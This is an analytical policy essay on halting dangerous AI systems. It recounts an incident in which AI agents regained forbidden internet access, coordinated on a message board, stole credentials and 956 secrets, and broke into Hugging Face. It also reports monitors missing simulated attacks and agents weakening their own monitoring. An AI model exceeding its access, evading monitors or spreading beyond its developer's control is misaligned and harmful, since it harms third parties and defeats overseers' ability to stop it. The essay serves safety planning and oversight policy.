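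A high grade does not mean that anyone has built what was graded, and progress since then has been uneven. Much of what the public knows about where the largest sites are comes from Epoch AI, which uses satellite images and permits. OpenAI has not finished its tools for halting evaluations across the company, though there is no obvious technological obstacle. The hardware features still need to be made more secure.

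Automated auditing, in which AI systems monitor the development of other AI systems, has moved fastest. Barnett and colleagues graded it low. OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works. The requirement covers all trial-and-error training and all evaluations in which models at or above the level of its GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Because OpenAI is monitoring itself, this does not give governments or rivals the independent assurance that a worldwide halt would require, but it does help with the narrower problem of noticing that something has gone wrong.

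Barnett and colleagues consider it "relatively technically straightforward" to shut down AI systems in an emergency if the systems remain inside data centres. OpenAI's experience mostly supports this, provided that someone knows the systems need to be shut down and where all of them are.

### Where the time goes

The total delay in stopping a system is the sum of four parts:

*total delay = detection + verification + decision + execution*

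Detection lasts from the first dangerous act until someone or something raises an alarm. Verification is the time it takes to confirm that the alarm is real, decision is the time it takes to choose a response, and execution is the time it takes to carry out that response.

OpenAI's timeline fills in most of these. Agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. The alert that led to the shutdown came at 12:03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 that day. The table combines verification and decision because the record does not separate them. The right-hand column shows what OpenAI's new response rule would allow if everything worked, and its figure for execution is an assumption.

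| Part of the delay | July 2026 | New rule, if it works |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 days 12 hours | 30 minutes |
| Verification and decision | 5 hours 34 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Execution | About a day to block the test, about four days to stop the model family | 10 minutes |

Detection took 98% of the time before responders began to act. It took nearly three quarters of the time until staff had reported the whole model family shut down, and just over half of the time until they found the leftover checkpoint on 29 July. The last share is lower because execution took about ten days by that measure.

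The other parts were shorter, but still long. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stopped run, agents stole login tokens, read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage and took control of the machine that hosted Artifactory. A faster decision that afternoon would have prevented most of this.

The answer also changes if response time is measured from an earlier point. A team at OpenAI saw signs of the message board and of forbidden internet access in late May, nearly eight weeks before the shutdown, and responders looked at the message board itself on 27 June. On this reading, OpenAI detected the problem quickly but failed to recognise how serious it was. This failure seems at least as important as the monitoring gap, because a better alarm would not have helped staff who had already seen the evidence and decided that the run could continue. Somani and colleagues had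 warned of this weakness in escalation a year earlier.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's new rule addresses both problems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the training run. OpenAI applies the same rule to activity other than training when an alert is among the most severe. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody responded to the alert, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown.

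The most valuable change is to make stopping the default. On 27 June, responders needed a reason to stop the run and did not think they had one. The new rule would require them to stop a run unless they could justify continuing it, and not fully understanding the situation would not be an adequate justification.

However, the rule does not guarantee a one-hour response. Both deadlines apply only after a monitor has detected something, so they don't limit how long dangerous activity can go unnoticed. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been a large improvement, but the alert could still have come up to two days after the agents first got back onto the internet. OpenAI had also tuned the monitors it used for its reviews to recognise the kinds of behaviour in this incident, so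 they may do worse on new kinds.

Monitors can miss many attacks. In a report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described testing its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times. According to Axios, half of the attacks evaded the monitor in every trial, and only eight were caught every time. The evaluator METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several more weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

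Missed incidents matter so much because they can last for days. Suppose a monitor catches some serious incidents within 30 minutes, and the rest take about 276 hours to detect, as the July incident did. If the monitor catches half of them, the average detection time is 138 hours. At 90% it is 28 hours, and at 99% it is still more than three hours. Catching a few more incidents would reduce these averages far more than cutting verification from 30 minutes to 15, which would have almost no effect. AI agents have sometimes weakened their own monitoring, so a company should not treat a lack of alerts as proof that nothing is wrong.

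False alarms make it harder to respond to every alert. Suppose a company runs a million agent tasks a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in 10,000. That is 100 false alarms a day, and if each takes half an hour to rule out, the company needs 50 hours of expert time every day. Tired staff might start to dismiss alarms quickly. OpenAI limits the problem by paging staff around the clock only for the most severe cases. Making jobs able to resume from where they stopped would also help, because a mistaken pause would then waste little work. Monitoring also takes computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that one new form, which samples every word fragment a model processes, requires about 20% extra computing power.

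In August 2026, OpenAI said that it had paused one kind of training for its next models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run of that kind on hold. The pause is good evidence that a leading company can halt frontier training and keep operating, but weak evidence about how quickly it could stop its systems, because managers had time to plan the pause and customers kept their service throughout.

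### A drill with a stopwatch

A company could measure its own delay fairly cheaply. An outside team would plant a harmless imitation of a dangerous event in a real research system at a random time, including nights and weekends, without warning the people who respond to alerts. For example, an agent might appear to reach a forbidden address and then start copies of itself under several accounts and with more than one cloud provider. The team would record when the imitation began, the first alert arrived, somebody confirmed it, somebody ordered a stop and the last copy stopped.

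The last of these times needs an independent check, because a company that has lost track of a copy will still report that it has finished. The outside team would know how many copies it had planted, and cloud providers could compare the company's list with their own records of which chips were in use. OpenAI plans to use automated probes to test whether its monitors work. Those probes would measure detection, but not whether staff respond to an alert, agree to stop the job and find every copy.

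A second, less frequent drill should cover a model that customers use. The company could switch the model off region by region during quiet hours, with the cloud providers and the grid operator taking part, and see which customers had no fallback.

A reasonable first target would be to stop every copy within one hour of the first dangerous act. In July, agents took less than 13 hours to spread from one Hugging Face process to several clusters, so a one-hour response would have prevented most of that damage. Some damage would still have occurred, because the agents posted the first stolen Hugging Face keys on their message board within 26 minutes. Faster agents will require a shorter target.

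A few successful drills would not be enough, because even a company that passed 30 in a row could have a true failure rate as high as 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The company should also publish its slowest time along with the average, since emergency planners would learn more from one drill that took a whole weekend than from 29 that took an hour each.

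## Stopping AI that runs beyond its developer's reach

OpenAI could stop its agents in July 2026 because they ran on computers it owned or rented. A developer cannot do the same after it has published a model's weights or a system has spread to other people's machines. It also has no control over a rival project in a country that refuses to halt. No available response to these situations is as reliable as ending a job in a data centre.

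### Published weights

On 23 July 2026, British and American government testers rated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations. Their preliminary assessments also found that its safeguards failed to prevent offensive use. Neither government had authority over Moonshot, which published the model's weights on 27 July. According to Forkast (2026), the download is about 1.56 terabytes, and anyone who has it can run the model without the safeguards on Moonshot's own service.

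After a model is published, a government with authority over its developer could still use a halt order to make the developer close its own service, take down the official download and stop work on the next version. The government could also forbid cloud companies in its territory to run the model. But it could not delete the copies that people had already saved, and it might not know who had them.

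The size of the model limits who can run it. Holding 1.56 terabytes of weights in memory takes about 20 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, although a compressed version would need fewer. Most households could not afford this, but a small company or a university could. An order that covered only large data centres would miss these users, but it would still make it very hard for anyone to run hundreds of thousands of copies at once, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*. This would limit how much work the published model could do.

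New legal powers would do little to change this. The bill described in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) would let the US Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that could cause catastrophic harm. A developer could obey such an order for its own service, but not for copies on other people's computers.

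The publication of model weights also limits what governments can achieve by halting unpublished models. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If governments stopped a closed model because of a dangerous ability but did not restrict publication, a downloadable model with the same ability might appear within a year.

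So action is most useful before a model is published. Barnett and colleagues see no technological obstacle to restricting the release of dangerous models. They give a low grade to technical alternatives, such as models that run only on particular hardware or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes. But a ban on all open models would sacrifice their benefits. *Beyond the binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations, credits open models with enabling research and giving more people access to powerful tools. A narrower rule seems better, such as an international agreement not to publish models that match expert virologists, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest in a paper mostly about a different problem.

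### A country that refuses to halt

One problem is what to do about a rival state's AI project. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025. A halt ordered by the US government would therefore affect most of them, but another government might see it as a chance to catch up.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states deter each other by threatening sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or could lose control of it. They therefore expect rivals to disable any state's project to achieve AI dominance, and think this prospect could discourage states from trying.

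The threats escalate in stages. A state would begin by spying on a rival's developers, and might then secretly degrade a training run. It would next launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them, followed by physical attacks. The final stage consists of large-scale attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could not protect its project well enough to ignore these threats. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction. They want states to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections that distinguish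 dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services, and eventually off switches that several countries control jointly.

Iran struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked it, according to *Data Center Warfare* by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the Modern War Institute. The strikes disrupted banks and payment platforms, and another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai a month later. This is good evidence that a state can hit such sites and that bystanders will suffer, but weak evidence about deterrence. Iran was not trying to stop an AI project, and the sites were outside the United States, whereas an attack on American or Chinese soil would be a far more serious step.

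### Can states see the danger, and does sabotage stop it?

A state has to notice a dangerous project before it can threaten it. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argues that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress because better algorithms matter too. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers in January 2025 with a strong model that cost much less than its American rivals. A state may miss such an advance and act too late, or see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack for no reason.

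Hendrycks and colleagues propose that the main trigger for an attack should be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, objects that AI will take over research gradually. Each increase will look like ordinary progress, so a state may never find a moment when an attack is justified. People who worry about gradual loss of control see the same difficulty in delegating to AI generally, and here it weakens a defence against abrupt loss.

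Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that threats can work without a precise trigger. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has used one to take down the US power grid. They also think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to act. The grid comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company can automate its research in private. Inspections would help, but Abecassis points out that states are supposed to obtain them by threatening sabotage, yet need them to know when to carry out the threat.

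Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, America and China often sabotage each other's AI projects, which slows both projects without stopping either. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is still useful if it slows a rival, makes it spend money on protection and steers it away from the most dangerous methods. This is a reasonable case for using sabotage to buy time, but they concede that it may not stop a project.

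In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND raise probably the most serious objection. As Hendrycks and Khoja quote them, a country that gives in to the threat of sabotage loses its AI programme, which is about what it would lose if the sabotage succeeded. It may therefore prefer to risk the sabotage.

A little arithmetic shows what would have to change. Let *V* be the value of winning the race, *s* the probability that sabotage stops the project, and *B* the value of whatever the country keeps if it complies. If a stopped project is worth nothing, complying is better only when

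*B* > (1 − *s*) × *V*

If winning is worth 100 to a country and sabotage works 90% of the time, continuing to race is worth 10 on average, so stopping has to let the country keep something worth more than 10. If it would keep nothing, even a tiny chance of winning makes it worth continuing. The proposal therefore depends on a believable promise to leave ordinary AI services alone. The alternative is to add punishments, such as attacks on other industries, which would make racing less attractive but war more likely.

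The nuclear comparison is less helpful than it looks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

*V*\* = (*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before the enemy can fire them, *D* is the damage if it fails, and *I* is the fixed cost of acting. With *I* = 1 and *D* = 100, a strike with a 50% chance of success requires a prize of 102, and one with a 10% chance requires 910. Reliable retaliation therefore makes waiting attractive. Waiting is dangerous in a race to superintelligence, because the loser may be unable to retaliate and both sides suffer if the winner loses control.

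Wildeford and Oscar Delaney make related criticisms in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, including that a victim might not know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because states would act before a rival finished its project. This answers the criticism about attribution, but it gives up much of what made nuclear deterrence stable. In the Cold War, both sides survived as long as neither acted, whereas under MAIM somebody has to spot each dangerous project and disable it in time.

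Hendrycks and Khoja are right that mistrust and mistaken attacks are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. But other ways of reducing these dangers deserve at least as much attention. Abecassis would set the trigger earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of chips, which are easier to observe, though this would delay some of AI's benefits. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and assurances to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, would rely on resilience and not try to slow AI down.

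### Last resorts against a system that has spread

Sabotage might disable a dangerous system still inside a rival's data centres, but not one that had spread around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do against such a system. He assumes that the AI is an imminent, catastrophic threat and can survive without human maintenance. He examines three options that might have global reach and could conceivably be used by the United States at short notice without other countries' help. Two would do the kind of damage that Gruetzemacher puts only in his highest severity class.

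The most destructive option is to detonate nuclear weapons in space, sending electromagnetic pulses towards the ground that could induce damaging voltages in electronics. Vermeer estimates that each pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 detonations. Even then, nobody knows how many computers would fail, because buildings provide a lot of shielding. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better protected.

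Power grids are probably easier to damage. Damaging them might cut off the AI's electricity, but it would also cut off power to hospitals and water systems. The attack makes sense only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers would also have to accept that they were not under attack, even though the launches would look exactly like a first strike. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all these conditions would hold. If the authorities knew where the AI was running, they could cut the power there and do much less harm.

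Shutting down the internet would be a way to stop the AI from spreading further or coordinating its copies. Vermeer looks at three methods.

| Method | What the United States would have to control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing the routes between major networks | Nearly all of the largest network companies, most of them probably abroad | Smaller and private networks might still carry traffic |
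| Shutting down the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses | Twelve organisations, nine of them with headquarters in the US | Stored records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and an AI might not need the system |
| Disconnecting internet exchanges and undersea cables | More than 1,000 exchanges and hundreds of cables | Too many other connections would remain |

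He considers the root servers the most tractable target, since the other three operators are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But the domain name system exists mainly for people's convenience, so losing it might hurt them more than it hurts the AI. Financial systems, public safety and industrial controls all depend on the internet, and a shutdown without preparation would do enormous harm. It would also only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove every copy without the internet to organise the work.

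The remaining option is to fight the AI with other, more specialised AI. One kind of program, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needed. Another, a hunter/killer, would find the rogue system and delete it. This approach would do less damage than the other options if it worked, and Vermeer thinks it relatively more likely to be effective. But nobody has built such tools for this purpose. Strict limits on a hunter/killer might cause it to lose, but loosening them enough for it to win might let it escape control too. The hunter/killer would have an advantage in computing power, because its operators could give it whole data centres while the rogue system had to scavenge.

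Vermeer suggests that a government could combine these options, starting with the specialised AI and keeping the nuclear pulses for last. However, the options might interfere with each other. For example, an internet shutdown would also cut off a hunter/killer program from most of the machines it was meant to clean.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably against an AI that has spread globally. Barnett and colleagues are also unsure that anyone could shut down a system running widely on personal computers. Vermeer's pessimism applies mainly to sudden action by one country, which is what he set out to examine. He thinks governments that planned together beforehand could respond locally and regionally, with a better chance of success and less damage.

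### How much early detection is worth

Suppose, as an invented example, that an escaped system would cause £10 trillion of damage. While it is in only a few data centres, responders have a 90% chance of stopping it, at a cost of £1 billion. After it has spread, they have a 10% chance, and the attempt costs £1 trillion. The expected loss is then about £1 trillion if somebody detects the system early and £10 trillion if nobody does. On these numbers, the late attempt costs as much as the damage it can be expected to prevent.

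Early detection is therefore worth about £9 trillion per incident. If the chance of such an incident is one in 1,000 each year, and better monitoring would catch a fifth of the cases that people would otherwise discover too late, the monitoring is worth up to £1.8 billion a year. At one in 100,000, it is worth up to £18 million. Nobody knows the actual probability, so we can't use the example to set a budget. But it does suggest that most of the money for responding to escapes should go to catching them early, however likely they are.

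False alarms also do far less harm at the early stage. A mistaken internet shutdown could kill people, so a government would need to be nearly certain before ordering one, and the system might spread further in the meantime.

This doesn't make an abrupt loss of control more or less likely than a gradual one, but it should change how people prepare for an abrupt loss. They have good reason to fund fast alarms and rehearsed shutdowns inside data centres, and much less reason to fund last-resort weapons. They should also take more interest in continuous monitoring and precommitted thresholds, which people usually recommend against gradual erosion, though the monitoring has to work within minutes. Vermeer's options offer almost nothing against gradual erosion, since there may be no rogue system to attack.

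The case for setting a rule in advance is clearest for published weights, because officials who hold an emergency meeting after publication have little left to decide. Governments could agree on a level of cyber or biological capability above which developers must not publish a model's weights, and give testers enough time and authority to enforce that limit. British and American testers had four days to test Kimi K3 and no authority to enforce such a limit.

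## Would officials and executives order a halt in time?

Even if engineers can stop a dangerous AI system, somebody has to order them to do it. An executive or official might hesitate because the model is valuable and the evidence of danger is weak. An official might also find that no law covers the situation.

Governments have little experience with such decisions. The best evidence comes from a set of crisis exercises in 2025 and one real order in June 2026, which concerned misuse of a model rather than loss of control. This evidence suggests that officials can act within days when they want to, and that a leading company will obey within hours. It is much less clear that officials would stop the right activity or act against a company they liked.

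### Four runs of Robot Insurgency

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise that RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. In each run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

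The exercise lasts two hours and has two turns. In the first, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the committee learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. They have spread around the world and begun taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

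In the first turn, participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. Participants saw these plans as mutually exclusive, because a government can hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation.

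This uncertainty could needlessly delay a halt. Participants also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. It therefore seems wise to authorise containment in advance and separately from any retaliation, so that a dispute over China's role does not hold it up.

Participants were mostly willing to act. In all four runs they wanted to shut down machines that the attackers might have infected, and fear of further attacks made them more willing to accept disruption. But they thought the government was bad at shutting machines down. Participants did not know which systems were most vulnerable, whether they could switch off some without switching off all, or how much economic damage a shutdown would do. Many of the robots might come from foreign manufacturers, whose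 help they would need. Participants in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the communications they needed to coordinate any response.

Participants still disagreed on some points. In two runs, some wanted to ask civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others thought vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed. In the second turn, all the groups wanted to fight back against the rogue AI, but their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

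The exercise is weaker evidence about whether officials would stop a model before it did any harm. The players knew of 26 deaths from the start, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* has only suspicious research results. The players also spent much of their time on robots and infrastructure rather than on whether to stop a company's newest model. Smith and colleagues set out to collect the issues, capabilities and plans that participants raised, and did not measure how long a group took to order a shutdown or how many groups would have ordered one.

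### The order to Anthropic

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

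The two sides disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only after the company refused. Anthropic said that a tester had found a narrow weakness and that it had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and which other public models shared.

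Officials had to improvise the legal basis for the order. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models. These controls let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on a company immediately, by letter. The government did not publish the letter, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reports that the government lifted the ban after several weeks.

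The US government has already stopped public access to a frontier model on disputed evidence, before any known catastrophe. That should make people less worried that officials would never act without proof. But the order restricted who could use the models. It did not forbid Anthropic's American staff from running them internally or training their successors, the activities that matter most in a scenario like *AI 2027*.

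Politics may also have made this order easier to give. The Pentagon had already broken with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new restriction. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to treat other models with similar cyber abilities the same way. If the quarrel influenced the decision, the order is weak evidence of how officials would treat a company they were on good terms with.

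### Two bills introduced on 23 July

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills on 23 July 2026 that would replace this improvisation with written rules. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, covers frontier AI broadly and includes a section on emergency orders. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sponsored by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, deals only with shutdowns.

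| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Trigger | An imminent catastrophic risk, even before any incident | An incident that has already happened |
| Can it stop deployment? | Yes | Yes |
| Can it stop internal use? | Yes | Unclear |
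| Can it stop training? | Yes | Not among the listed actions |
| Duration | Up to 45 days, then renewable orders of up to 90 days | No limit stated |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million per violation per day, and ten years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million per day |
| Checks that the company obeyed | No specific procedure | Audits, remote data or on-site inspection |
| Duty to keep a working means of shutdown | Not explicit | Yes |

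The FRONTIER Act would let officials act earlier and stop more. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also be helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition comes almost word for word from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. California wrote it to decide what companies must disclose, so it may not be the best test of when to stop a model.

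Under this bill the Secretary could issue a provisional order before completing a technical assessment and, if the danger was close enough, without warning the company. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. Before a final order, courts could suspend the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs.

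The AI Kill Switch Act sets a lower bar, but officials would have to wait for the AI to do something, and a strong warning from a safety test would not be enough. They could act if a system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused $100 million of damage. Even if no one had died, they could also act if a system interfered with a lawful shutdown, hid its actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

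The bill's practical provisions are better. Officials would check that a company had stopped its model, so they might catch a leftover copy like the one OpenAI overlooked in July. They would also be asked to consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier model. A minister or secretary would find it much easier to stop a model if hospitals could keep using last year's version.

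The fines may not deter the largest companies. The AI Kill Switch Act applies to firms that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, or about $1.4 million a day, so a fine of $20 million a day would quickly ruin the smallest of them. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to disobey for a long time. The prison sentences in the other bill are probably a stronger threat to an executive tempted to keep a model running.

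The obvious solution is to combine the broader powers of one with the preparation and inspections of the other. Congress would have to do this deliberately, because the FRONTIER Act lets federal officials restrict a model over imminent catastrophic risk only under its own provisions, unless another law expressly refers to it.

### Would they have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, and the AI Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens inside "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws). Both Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* point out that the bill might therefore not cover the event its sponsors used to promote it.

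The sponsors did not draft the exclusion with that event in mind. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and eight days before OpenAI identified its models as the cause. Some exclusion also makes sense because testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and companies would test less if they risked a shutdown order every time they succeeded.

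The government could argue that the exclusion did not apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents running commands on another company's servers have left any such environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's lawyers could argue that this phrase covers the whole evaluation. The agents' unauthorised internet access in May would be an easier case, because it began in training. The bill applies to companies that offer "such technology" to third parties, and it is also unclear whether that includes a company that sells other models but had not released this one.

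Even if the bill had clearly applied, it would probably not have sped up the response. A company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so the report would have been due on 4 August, six days after its staff found the leftover checkpoint.

The emergency section of the FRONTIER Act covers internal use and does not exclude testing. However, the Secretary would have had to conclude that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. The break-in caused far less harm than that. A worried Secretary could have pointed to what the same agents might attack next, but a cautious one would probably have waited.

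Two changes would fix most of this: ending the testing exclusion as soon as a system reaches computers outside the test, and requiring companies to report such an escape within hours.

### What the law allows today

Neither bill is law. Broadband Breakfast reported in late November 2026 that the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, when unfinished bills expire. If Congress doesn't, he could reintroduce it from a stronger position, because Democrats will control the next House and have elected him to their House leadership.

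The main dispute over the FRONTIER Act is about state powers, not emergency orders. The version Obernolte introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws offering more protection, but the new bill text had not yet appeared. The Act's exclusivity clause binds only federal officials, so it would not by itself prevent a state from creating its own shutdown power. SB 53 does not create one, since it relies on disclosure.

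The Senate has been no quicker. On 16 September, Republican John Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, but fellow Republican Rand Paul blocked it (Touchberry, 2026, *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul*). Eleven other AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

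In Britain, the Commons had yet to act on the March amendment about emergency shutdown powers by May 2026. The government later refused to ban superintelligence, which leaves such powers possible but does not suggest much urgency.

According to The Next Web, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Restricting market access would stop European customers from using a dangerous model, but an American company could keep running it for its own research. Some lawyers also argue that the European law's research exemption covers internal tests, which would leave much the same gap as the AI Kill Switch Act does.

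### False alarms, politics and orders without an end

The June order is the critics' best example of a false alarm. R Street, a free-market think tank, quotes a cybersecurity researcher who reviewed the findings and thought the testers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask. All software has vulnerabilities, so a government that treats each new one as an emergency could switch off a company's products whenever it liked. CEPA adds that the order angered Europeans and harmed people using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

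False alarms are certain to happen, but they are mainly a reason to keep the first order short. Suppose that an alarm has probability *p* of being real, that stopping the model would then prevent damage *D*, and that each day of the halt costs *c*. An order lasting *d* days is worthwhile if

*p* × *D* > *c* × *d*

If a halt costs $100 million a day and a real emergency would cost $100 billion, a 45-day order is justified only if the probability of an emergency is above 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for a three-day order. Officials could therefore act on much weaker evidence if the order expired after three days unless investigators found a reason to extend it. Investigators would need to learn enough in that time, which is another reason to prepare them beforehand.

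The possibility of political abuse is harder to deal with. Only days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. But Rozenshtein notes that Amodei wanted outside assessments and protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, and the order included neither.

Supporters of legislation can reply that officials issued the June order even without a law, and that the lack of one left them free to do so without published standards. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to tell Congress within three days, publish final orders and give written reasons. The Secretary would also have to show at a hearing that the evidence supported the order.

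This is a good reply, but the bill's protections have gaps. The Secretary could choose the hearing officer, and a provisional order could keep a product off the market for six weeks before a court could consider whether the evidence justified it. A hostile administration could badly damage a company in that time. It might also avoid the bill by citing a different reason, such as export control, since the exclusivity clause applies only to action based on imminent catastrophic risk. Letting a court review the evidence within a week would reduce the danger without delaying the first order.

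Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a halt, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The two bills answer some of these questions, but differently. The FRONTIER Act is clearer about what triggers an order and what it covers than the other bill, which also has no rule for when an order must end. A company can ask Homeland Security to reconsider, but the request is denied if the department does not reply within five days.

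The FRONTIER Act requires each order to state what would end it, and gives the Secretary 14 days to answer a company's request to lift it. Choosing those conditions is harder. If officials stopped a model because it was hiding its intentions, its good behaviour in later tests would not prove much. It would be safer to lift the order once the company had contained the model, for example by reducing its permissions and having outsiders check how it is monitored.

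The opinion article *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) in the Washington Examiner raises in its title the worry that the switch itself could cause a disaster. An attacker who gained control of a shutdown system could turn off a model that thousands of businesses relied on. But companies can already switch off their own models, and the AI Kill Switch Act would leave those controls with them. The government would send the company an order and would have no shutdown control of its own. This objection would apply much more strongly to a mechanism built into every chip.

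### What executives might do without an order

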